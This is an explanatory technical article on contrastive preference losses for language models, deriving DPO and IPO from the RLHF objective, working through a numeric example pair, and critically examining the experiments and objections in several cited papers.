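# Contrastive preference losses: how DPO, IPO, KTO and their relatives differ

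## What do these losses replace, and how does the basic one, DPO, work?

Contrastive preference losses train a language model to make better answers more probable relative to worse ones, using answers that people or another model have already compared. Developers apply them late in training, after the model has learned to continue text and follow instructions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the best-known of these losses, DPO. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO followed within about a year, and most of them change one part of DPO's formula.

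DPO is an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was previously the usual way to train language models on preferences. In RLHF, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips both stages but keeps the mathematical objective behind them.

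### Responses, demonstrations and comparisons

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), and the logarithm of that product is a sum over the positions t:

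log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

Here π is the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The log-probability of a response is a large negative number even when the response is good. For example, a response of twenty tokens, each with a probability of about 8 per cent, has a log-probability of about −50, which is a probability of about 2 in 10^22. This number means little alone, but it is useful when compared with the log-probability of a second response, or of the same response under a second model.

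The simplest way to shape a model's answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good answers and train the model to imitate them by minimising −log π(y|x) on each. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this gives the model no signal from incorrect answers. Good demonstrations are also expensive. Rafailov and colleagues observe that it is often easier to collect judgments about which of two answers is better than to collect expert answers.

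The training data therefore consists of preference pairs. Someone samples two answers to the same prompt, usually from the SFT model, and a judge picks one. Each record contains the prompt x, the preferred response y_w (w for winning) and the dispreferred response y_l (l for losing). According to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on RLHF, the judge in most DPO training today is a strong language model.

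### The Bradley-Terry model and the RLHF objective

To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about where they come from. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that a judge picks the first of two responses with probability

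p(y_1 beats y_2) = exp(r(x, y_1)) / [exp(r(x, y_1)) + exp(r(x, y_2))] = sigmoid(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent. A lead of one unit gives 73 per cent and a lead of two gives 88. Only the difference counts: adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO depends on this. The model has a cost as well. If every response carries a single number, then preferences must form a ranking, whereas real judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes.

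The reward model estimates the hidden score. Developers usually take a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs one number, and minimise −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The second stage of RLHF trains the policy against these rewards. For each prompt the policy should maximise

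E[r(x, y)] − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with y drawn from the policy itself. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen model that is normally the SFT model from which training started. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement. It is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient beta sets the price of each unit of divergence.

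Without the penalty, the policy would learn to produce whatever text the reward model scores highest. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and Rafailov and colleagues give this as the main reason for keeping the policy close to the reference model. They add that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-reward answer.

The objective is short but complicated to optimise. Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients can't flow from the reward back through the sampled words. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy has to generate new responses throughout training. Xiao and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The procedure also has many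 settings to tune and is sensitive to them.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper. Fix a prompt and write out the KL divergence, and the task is to maximise the average of r(x, y) − beta × log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −beta turns this into a minimisation of the average of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/beta

The last two terms combine into the logarithm of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta), the reference model's probability multiplied up or down according to reward. If that product were a probability distribution, the whole expression would be the KL divergence between the policy and it, and the best policy would simply equal it. The product does not sum to one over all responses, however. Call its sum Z(x), the normalising constant or partition function, and divide by it:

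π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the first is never negative and is zero only when π = π_opt, so π_opt is the optimal policy.

The formula reweights each response's probability under the reference model by the exponential of its reward divided by beta. One extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 2.7 when beta is 1, by 7.4 when beta is 0.5 and by 22,000 when beta is 0.1. These probabilities can't be computed directly in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses of twenty tokens alone.

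Researchers knew this solution well before 2023. Rafailov and colleagues used it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = beta × log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + beta × log Z(x)

so the optimal policy determines the reward, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, and both rewards contain the same beta × log Z(x). It cancels. What remains is

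p(y_w beats y_l) = sigmoid(beta × h)

where h, the margin, compares two log-ratios. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and h is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus the log-ratio of the dispreferred one. The intractable sum has gone, and everything in the formula is something that a computer can read off in one pass through each model.

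The last step is the one that trains a reward model, maximum likelihood on the recorded choices, with the trainable policy standing where π_opt stood. The DPO loss for one pair is

L = −log sigmoid(beta × h)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Beta times the log-ratio now plays the part of the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. Their subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this double role: fitting the reward and finding the best policy for it have become one computation.

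Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping Z(x) does not exclude any possible reward function. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same choices under Bradley-Terry and the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective, so the data and the objective give no way to distinguish them. Within each such group, exactly one function has the form beta × log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. Rafailov and colleagues also extend the derivation to rankings of more than two responses.

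The loss takes a few lines of code. For each pair, the program uses four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of the two models, and it generates no text during training. The reference model never changes, so the program can compute that model's log-probabilities once and store them, which according to Lambert cuts peak memory by about half. Where no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that as the reference, so that the reference model has been trained on the kind of text in the data. They set beta to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for one summarisation task.

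### One pair, worked through

Take a single pair as a running example. The policy has already trained for a while and has moved away from the reference model.

| | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 20 | 26 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −50 | −48 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −48 | −52 |
| Log-ratio | +2 | −4 |
| Implicit reward at beta = 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

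The reference model gave the dispreferred response about 7.4 times the probability of the preferred one (exp(2) ≈ 7.4). The policy makes the preferred response 55 times as probable as the other. The margin is h = 2 − (−4) = 6. At beta = 0.1, the implicit reward model gives a 65 per cent chance, sigmoid(0.6), that a judge picks the preferred response, and the loss is −log 0.646 = 0.437. Before training, when the policy was identical to the reference model, every log-ratio was zero and the loss was log 2, or 0.693.

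The gradient shows what happens next. Differentiating the loss with respect to the policy's parameters gives

gradient of L = −beta × sigmoid(−beta × h) × [gradient of log π(y_w|x) − gradient of log π(y_l|x)]

The bracket fixes the direction. A training step moves against the gradient, which pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down. The factor in front, beta × sigmoid(−beta × h), is the weight, and it fixes how hard the pair pushes. Apart from beta, the weight is the probability that the implicit reward model assigns to the wrong order. Pairs that the policy still misorders, relative to the reference model, pull strongly; pairs with a wide margin hardly pull at all. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints the weight with the two responses swapped, which would reverse this behaviour. The version in the main text is the right one.)

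For the running pair, the weight is 0.1 × sigmoid(−0.6) = 0.035, down from 0.050 at the start of training. It would be 0.065 if the margin were −6 instead of +6. The weight is still about 70% of its starting value, so training continues to widen the margin. At h = 30 the weight would be down to 0.005, but it never reaches zero.

Rafailov and colleagues tested what happens without the weight by using unlikelihood training, which raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) with constant strength. On summarisation prompts, the trained model produced a few words of English and then repeated "when" to the end of the output. They suggest that unconstrained minimisation is the cause. A log-probability has no lower bound, so training keeps pushing it down on bad responses until the model loses its general ability to write. In DPO, the weight shrinks as the model learns to rank each pair correctly.

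In DPO, beta determines the margin h that best fits the labels, a less obvious role than in RLHF, since DPO never measures a KL divergence during training. Suppose that judges who saw the running pair many times chose y_w in 90 per cent of cases. Under Bradley-Terry the rewards then differ by log 9, about 2.2, and the average loss over those labels is lowest where beta × h equals 2.2. The best margin is therefore 22 at beta = 0.1 but only 4.4 at beta = 0.5, so a larger beta keeps the policy nearer to the reference model. Most datasets, however, hold one label per pair, which amounts to a preference rate of 100 per cent. No finite margin minimises the loss in that case, and Azar and colleagues based their overfitting criticism on this point.

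The loss also depends on the four log-probabilities only through h. If both of the policy's values fall by 8, to −56 and −60, the margin, the loss and the weight don't change.

### What the derivation assumes

The closed-form optimum is exact only if the policy can be any probability distribution. Rafailov and colleagues state this condition in an appendix, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, repeats it. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

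*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward function the network can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number θ gives them probabilities in proportion to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so all three start out equally likely. If nearly all comparisons in the dataset are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ because judges tend to favour the first. This also makes the second response less likely, although it is the best of the three. At beta = 10, training ends near θ = 0.1, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward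 model would have lowered θ.

The example is deliberately tiny, and a transformer with billions of parameters is much less constrained. The example proves that DPO can fail to improve a model even with clean, unlimited data, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real training. Gopalan and colleagues also propose adding auxiliary variables to the loss to compensate for rewards that the network cannot express. In their experiments on language models, this method matched held-out human preferences better than plain DPO did.

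Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than its rival. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favors the dispreferred response. DPO then rewards the policy for improving on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order. For the running pair, a policy with log-probabilities of −49.5 for the preferred response and −48.5 for the dispreferred one has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.644, below the starting value of 0.693, but it still writes the dispreferred response 2.7 times as often.

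Their observation about the loss is correct, but their claim that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent goes further than the algebra supports. The identity that links reward and policy holds whichever response the optimal policy favours. Given unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and an unrestricted policy, DPO and RLHF reach the same margin, which is the reward difference divided by beta. Yang and colleagues grant that, under the condition they describe, RLHF also produces a policy that prefers the worse response, and they regard this as the correct trade-off between reward and divergence. For the running pair at beta = 0.1, this would happen only if the reward difference were below 0.2, meaning that judges chose y_w less than 55 per cent of the time.

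They also warn that the shrinking weight can stall training before the policy ranks the two responses correctly. The risk grows with the size of the reference model's error. In the running pair, the two responses become equally likely at h = 2, where the weight has fallen only from 0.050 to 0.045. If the reference model had preferred the wrong response by 100 units of log-probability instead of 2, the weight at that point would be about 0.000005, and training would have stalled long before.

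### Why a family grew from DPO

"Contrastive" refers to the bracket in the gradient, where one response has a plus sign and another has a minus sign, so the model learns from the contrast between them. Supervised fine-tuning has only the plus sign. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compared DPO-style training with fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, in synthetic tasks and on two full-scale preference datasets, and found that the contrastive loss widened the likelihood gap between preferred and dispreferred responses more. DPO and its relatives are also commonly called "offline contrastive" methods, a label that *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses to distinguish them from reinforcement learning. Offline means the responses exist before training starts, whereas in RLHF the policy keeps producing new ones.

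Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC-HF), a loss of the same type, appeared slightly before DPO. Its main term is max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)), which falls to zero once the preferred response's log-probability leads the other's by a fixed amount δ. In the running pair the policy's lead is 4, so with δ = 1 this term is already zero. A second term continues supervised training on good responses. Liu and colleagues describe two further methods from the same period, RRHF and PRO, which learn from ranked lists of several responses. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert attributes SLiC-HF's lack of popularity to "a combination of luck and effectiveness".

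DPO also differed from the earlier contrastive losses in its theoretical basis. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) remarks that the earlier losses are intuitive but have no clear connection to maximising expected reward. DPO was derived from the objective that the field already used, so anyone who disliked a result could change a step in the derivation.

DPO also spread because it came at a good time and took less compute. Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most openly released "aligned" models had only been through supervised fine-tuning. DPO needed no reward model and no sampling loop, and it matched or beat PPO in the paper's experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. People still needed until the autumn to find suitable data and settings, especially learning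 rates much lower than they expected. Then two openly released chat models, Zephyr-β and Tülu 2, showed that the method worked, and Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B later used DPO or a variant of it.

DPO has many variants because each takes little effort to try. Azar and colleagues replaced the function applied to the margin (IPO), and Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the need for pairs (KTO). ORPO and SimPO dropped the reference model, and the offset version of DPO requires a wider margin when one response is much better than the other. Munos and colleagues proposed a game between two policies in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and later work such as *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) adapted the idea to losses of this kind.

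DPO is still in use, often for a purpose somewhat different from its original one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) treats preference tuning as "a stage of contrastive learning" that adds capability beyond what supervised fine-tuning can give. For many of the pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model writes the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes the dispreferred one. The developers rely on the gap in quality between the two responses instead of having a judge compare them.

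*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same recipe applied to a mixture-of-experts model, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. At first DPO converged but lowered the model's accuracy on benchmarks. The developers had configured the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across those parts for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages, so they switched them off. DPO then made the model's responses more helpful and preserved its reasoning.

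## Why does the loss of Azar and colleagues aim at a fixed gap?

On a dataset with one label per pair, no finite margin minimises the DPO loss. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) traced this behaviour to one function in the training objective and changed it, producing identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO trains the margin h towards the fixed value 1/(2 × beta) and penalises an overshoot as heavily as an equal shortfall.

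### One objective behind RLHF and DPO

RLHF maximises a reward. Azar and colleagues start one step earlier, from the preference probabilities themselves. Let p(y beats y') be the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers y to y', and let mu be the distribution from which the responses in the dataset come. For each prompt the policy should maximise

E[Psi(p(y beats y'))] − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

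where y comes from the policy and y' from mu. Psi can be any function that never decreases. It determines how much a given preference probability is worth.

RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, Psi(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). This function is the inverse of the sigmoid, so under the Bradley-Terry model Psi(p(y beats y')) equals r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over y' turns the second term into a constant, which has no effect on the best policy. The full objective is then expected reward minus the KL penalty, which is the RLHF objective. An appendix to the paper proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when the Bradley-Terry model does not accurately describe the judges' preferences, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite.

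With log-odds, small increases in a preference probability count heavily when it is already near 100 per cent. Raising it from 99 to 99.33 per cent adds 0.41 to Psi, the same as raising it from 50 to 60 per cent. Azar and colleagues object that Psi has no upper limit.

### The overfitting argument

The general objective has the same kind of exact solution as the RLHF objective, with the average of Psi in the place of the reward:

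π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(E[Psi(p(y beats y'))]/beta) / Z

If every judge prefers y to y', the preference probability is 1. The sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity, so the Bradley-Terry model can fit this preference only with an infinite difference in reward. Dividing that difference by beta leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy gives y' a probability of zero whatever beta is. The KL penalty restrains the policy less as a preference approaches certainty.

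Few real preferences are certain, but small samples can make them look that way. If 80 per cent of judges prefer y and the dataset has three independent judgments of the pair, all three favour y about half the time (0.8 cubed is 0.51). With a single judgment, the usual case, the observed rate is always 0 or 1, so DPO's exact optimum would give every dispreferred response zero probability.

RLHF starts from the same labels and the same Bradley-Terry model, but Azar and colleagues expect the problem to be milder there. A reward model's outputs are always finite, and because developers regularise it and stop training it after a while, it underfits the labels. If it assigns a reward difference of 3 to some pair, the optimal margin is 30 at beta = 0.1 and 3 at beta = 1, so beta again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this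 accidental protection.

The argument's weak point is that it describes the end of training, and developers stop long before then. With plain gradient descent on an isolated pair, DPO's margin eventually grows as the logarithm of the number of steps, divided by beta, so a larger beta still keeps the policy closer to the reference model at any realistic stopping point. Azar and colleagues acknowledge early stopping as a remedy, but they wanted a loss whose optimum is itself close to the reference model.

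### Deriving the squared loss

They fix this by setting Psi(q) = q, the identity function, which gives IPO its name. The objective becomes the probability that a response from the policy beats one from mu, minus the KL penalty. The reward of a response is now its average win rate against mu, w(y), which lies between 0 and 1. Two win rates differ by at most 1, so no margin at the optimum can exceed 1/beta.

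Dividing the exact solution for one response by that for another cancels Z, as in DPO, and leaves

h(y, y') = [w(y) − w(y')]/beta

There is one such equation for every pair of responses, and the optimal policy satisfies all of them. Azar and colleagues turn the system into a least-squares problem, which is to minimise the average over pairs of

(h(y, y') − [w(y) − w(y')]/beta)²

This expression is quadratic in the policy's log-probabilities, so it has no false minima.

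The win rates are unknown. Measuring w(y) for even one response would take many rival responses and many judges, but the dataset has only one label I for each pair, equal to 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. Azar and colleagues prove that replacing w(y) − w(y') in the formula with the label I changes the average loss only by a constant. The replacement is wrong for any particular pair, because the label averages to p(y beats y'), which generally differs from w(y) − w(y'), but the errors cancel over the whole distribution of pairs.

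To see why, write s(y) for the log-ratio of y, so that h = s(y) − s(y'). Once the squares are expanded, the label affects training only through the average of h × I. The average of s(y) × I equals the average of s(y) × w(y), because y wins at the rate w(y). The average of s(y') × I equals the average of s(y') × (1 − w(y')), because y wins exactly when y' loses. Since y and y' follow the same distribution, subtracting the second average from the first gives the average of (2w(y) − 1) × s(y). The corresponding term with the true win rates, h × [w(y) − w(y')], has the same average, because a response drawn from this distribution beats another draw from it half the time on average.

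Both calculations need two independent draws from the same distribution. Pairs like Olmo 3's break that condition, because a large model writes the preferred response and a small model writes the dispreferred one. One can still minimise the squared loss on such pairs, but the proof no longer connects that loss to the objective.

Each record gives two terms, because one can read it in either order. Read as (y_w, y_l), it has the label 1 and the target 1/beta. Read as (y_l, y_w), it has the label 0 and the target 0. The average of the two squared errors is

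½ × [(h − 1/beta)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2 × beta))² + constant

and dropping the constant gives the IPO loss for one pair:

L = (h − 1/(2 × beta))²

The fixed gap is the midpoint between the target for a win and the target for a loss.

### The worked pair

At beta = 0.1 the midpoint is 5. The running pair has a margin of 6, so its IPO loss is 1, down from 25 at the start of training. Because the margin is now above the midpoint, the next step reduces it by making the preferred response less likely relative to the dispreferred one, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

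At the target, the policy makes the preferred response about 20 times as probable as the dispreferred one. The logarithm of that ratio is 3, which is the target of 5 minus the 2 units by which the reference model favours the dispreferred response. A larger beta can leave the pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens even at zero IPO loss whenever the reference model favours the dispreferred response by more than 1/(2 × beta). For the running pair, this means any beta above 0.25. At beta = 0.5, the target is 1, less than the 2 units needed to reverse the order.

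Every record has the same target, but repeated labels can still show how strong a preference is. If judges disagree about a pair, some records pull h towards +5 and others towards −5, and the best margin is (p − ½)/beta. The table compares this with DPO's best margin, log(p/(1 − p))/beta, for a pair whose two responses appear in no other comparison.

| Share of judges who prefer y_w | Best margin under DPO, beta = 0.1 | Best margin under IPO, beta = 0.1 |
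|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no finite value | 5 |

The same beta therefore constrains the policy much more tightly in IPO than in DPO, even when preferences are far from certain. Comparing the two losses at equal beta mostly shows the effect of different regularisation strengths.

Publications print IPO's target as 1, ½ or 1/(2 × beta), depending on how they scale the expression. Multiplying both h and the target by beta gives (beta × h − ½)², the form in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). Multiplying by 2 × beta gives (2 × beta × h − 1)². All three forms have their minimum at the same margin. But if an author absorbs the 2 into the coefficient and writes (beta × h − 1)², a beta of 0.1 puts the target at 10 instead of 5. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*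 (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the inverse of the beta in this section, so its target is half its own beta.

Rescaling also changes the size of the gradient. At beta = 0.1, the gradients of the form with ½ are 100 times smaller than those of (h − 5)², so a learning rate that works for one form may fail for the other.

### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, which have no prompt and only a few actions, each representing a whole response. In the simplest case, there are two actions, the first always wins, and the reference policy is uniform. DPO's optimum gives the first action a probability of 1 at every beta. IPO's optimum gives it a probability of sigmoid(1/(2 × beta)), which is 99.3 per cent at beta = 0.1, 62 per cent at beta = 1 and 51 per cent at beta = 10.

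They then trained small policies on samples of three actions, a, b and c. The dataset D1 contains one comparison of each pair: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO moved all the probability to a for every beta they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform policy when beta was large. The results barely varied across ten random seeds.

The records in D1 also can't all reach IPO's target at once. At beta = 0.1 each of the three margins should be 5, but the margin between a and c is the sum of the other two. The squared loss is lowest when the margin between a and c is 6.7 and the other two are 3.3 each.

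The training was much longer than a language model's training on preference data. Each step drew nine comparisons from a dataset of only three, so each one came up about 54,000 times, whereas developers usually pass over a preference dataset once or a few times. DPO's collapse in D1 therefore confirms where its optimum lies, but not how close a language model gets to it.

The result also depends on the labels being consistent with some ranking. Azar and colleagues mention a second dataset, D2, in which a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, but they set it aside. On D2, the three margins must add up to zero, and the DPO loss is lowest when all of them are zero. DPO would therefore leave the reference policy unchanged, even though every observed preference is unanimous. Language-model datasets resemble D1 more than D2, because a response that appears in only one pair can't be part of a cycle.

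In a further experiment, Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives the probability of an action that never wins to zero at every beta, while IPO lowers it only as far as beta allows. They consider this case more common in practice, because a small dataset drawn from a huge set of responses will contain many that never won. The dataset they print, D3, cannot have produced this result. It contains a beating b and b beating a, but action c doesn't appear, so neither loss has a gradient that would move c relative to the others. The reported curves would fit a dataset in which c had lost at least once, and the claim is correct for such a dataset.

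The last experiment gives the policy full preference probabilities over four actions, and the preferences among the first three form a cycle. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the printed probabilities.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average win rate | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
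| Action 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | −1.15 |
| Action 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.27 |
| Action 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Azar and colleagues report that at beta = 0.1, IPO picks action 4, which no other action beats, and DPO picks action 1. They say action 1's 99 per cent win rate over action 2 skews DPO towards it. The win rates in the table explain IPO's choice but not DPO's. Action 4 also has higher average log-odds than action 1, so the log-odds objective would select it too.

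These preferences break the Bradley-Terry model, so that objective doesn't describe DPO exactly, and we have to minimise the DPO loss itself. At its minimum, the implicit rewards predict each action's actual average win rate, and a higher implicit reward always means a higher predicted rate. DPO therefore ranks actions by average win rate, as IPO does, and with uniform sampling and a uniform reference policy it should also pick action 4. Some difference between the printed set-up and the one they ran, perhaps in the sampling, must account for the reported choice. DPO and IPO differ in how far they favour the best response, but the experiment doesn't support the claim that they differ in which response they rank best.

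Azar and colleagues did not train a language model. They leave that to future work but conclude that their small experiments "are sufficient to prove" IPO's advantage in learning from sampled preferences.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss depends on the log-probabilities only through the margin. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that the loss keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's ratio but does not keep either probability close to its reference value. In the running pair, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a margin of 5 and a loss of zero. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same margin and loss, although the preferred response is 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model. The KL penalty in the original objective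 would be very different for these two policies.

The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may not appear in the data. Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO optimum is unique if mu gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce and to no others. In an appendix, they give an example where this condition fails. The reference policy is uniform over three responses, but the dataset compares only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between those two but does not constrain the third's probability. If the first always wins and beta = 1, the probabilities (0.62, 0.38, 0) and (0.31, 0.19, 0.50) both minimize the loss.

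Every practical dataset is in this position, since it holds only two or a few of the astronomically many possible responses to each prompt. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the KL regularisation fails in IPO as it does in DPO. That overstates the problem in real training, which starts from the reference model and stops after a limited number of updates, so most of the policy's behaviour has little chance to change. But the starting point and the length of training protect the unseen responses from change, and beta does so only indirectly. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a supervised term on the data that trained the reference model. This term acts on the probabilities themselves instead of their ratios.

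### Objections to a uniform target

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, confirm the central claim about IPO but criticise both IPO and DPO. They show that when the observed preference rates are all 0 or 1, DPO's exact optimum doesn't depend on the reference model at any beta, whereas IPO's optimum moves from the reference model towards the single best response as beta falls. They add that in practice DPO-trained models do reflect the reference model, more so at larger beta, and attribute this to early stopping and other training constraints.

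Their criticism concerns prompts on which the reference model is already good. They call a policy optimal if its relative probabilities match the judges' preferences, so that a response preferred by 90 per cent of judges is nine times as probable as its rival. Suppose two prompts both have that 90 per cent preference, but the reference model's odds for the preferred response are 9 to 1 on the first and 1 to 9 on the second. IPO at beta = 0.1 adds a margin of 4 to the log-odds in both cases. The second prompt ends at about 6 to 1, close to the optimal 9 to 1, and the first ends at about 490 to 1.

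Hu and colleagues prove that every loss in a broad family, including DPO and IPO, has this problem. These losses depend on the policy only through its change from the reference model, so equal preferences produce equal changes. If training improves the policy on the bad prompt, it must also move the policy away from the optimum on the good one.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the policy is for. Under the RLHF objective, a policy that only mirrors the judges is not optimal, because it could get more reward by giving the better response more often. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, defend mirroring with an example of three responses, two almost equally good and one bad. A policy that only maximised reward would give just the marginally better one, whereas a model that people use for varied answers should give both good ones. This is a reasonable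 view, but it is an objection to the objective that IPO and DPO share, not to how IPO optimises it.

The 2025 paper replaces the margin with a bounded quantity. One of its losses trains the preferred response's share of the pair's total probability towards a weighted average of the reference model's share and the label. On the good prompt above, the reference share and the average label are both 0.9, so the policy does not change.

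Hu and colleagues also argue in this paper that IPO can be unstable, because both 1/(2 × beta) and the reference model's log-probability gap can be arbitrarily large, and the squared loss turns large errors into large gradients. The concern about beta is easy to confirm, since at beta = 0.1 the factor in front of IPO's gradient is 10 at the start of training, compared with 0.05 for DPO. At beta = 0.01, IPO's factor is 100. The reference gap matters less than they suggest, because training normally starts from the reference model, where h is zero for every pair regardless of that gap.

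### How the sampled responses shape the optimum

IPO scores a response by its average win rate against mu, so its optimum depends on which responses the developers sampled. DPO's optimum does not, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and −4, and that beta is 0.1. DPO's optimal margin between the two good responses is 10 for any sampling that covers all three. IPO's is about 0.6 if 80 per cent of the samples are the bad response and the rest are divided equally between the good ones, because both good responses beat the bad one nearly every time and so have similar win rates. IPO's margin rises to about 2.1 if 90 per cent of the samples are good responses, again divided equally.

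Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this effect. Under certain conditions on the preferences, sampling the better responses more often widens the gaps between them. The trained policy then discriminates better but produces less varied output. The conditions hold, for example, when a few good responses compete and a long tail of bad ones loses to all of them.

Sampling can also change the ranking. Chen and colleagues show that for any fixed mu, there are preferences under which one response beats every other but IPO doesn't rank it first. With uniform sampling, their construction gives a response A that beats both B and C 58 per cent of the time, while B beats C 92 per cent of the time. The average win rates are 0.56 for A and 0.61 for B, so IPO raises B more than A. DPO would do the same here, since it ranks by the same averages.

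If mu consists mostly of A, the problem disappears, because A wins half its comparisons with itself and the others win fewer than half against it. Sampling from a model that already tends to write good responses therefore helps. The problem also never arises when preferences between distant ranks are at least as strong as those between nearer ones, as they are in every Bradley-Terry model.

The dependence on sampling becomes more serious when developers repeat the procedure, collecting new comparisons from each trained policy. Chen and colleagues analyse a loop in which some samples come from the current policy and the reference model may change with it. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model, and preferences follow a strict ranking like the one just described, the advantages add up over the rounds until the policy produces only one response. A fixed reference model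 prevents complete collapse, but a small beta or a large share of on-policy samples can bring the policy close to it.

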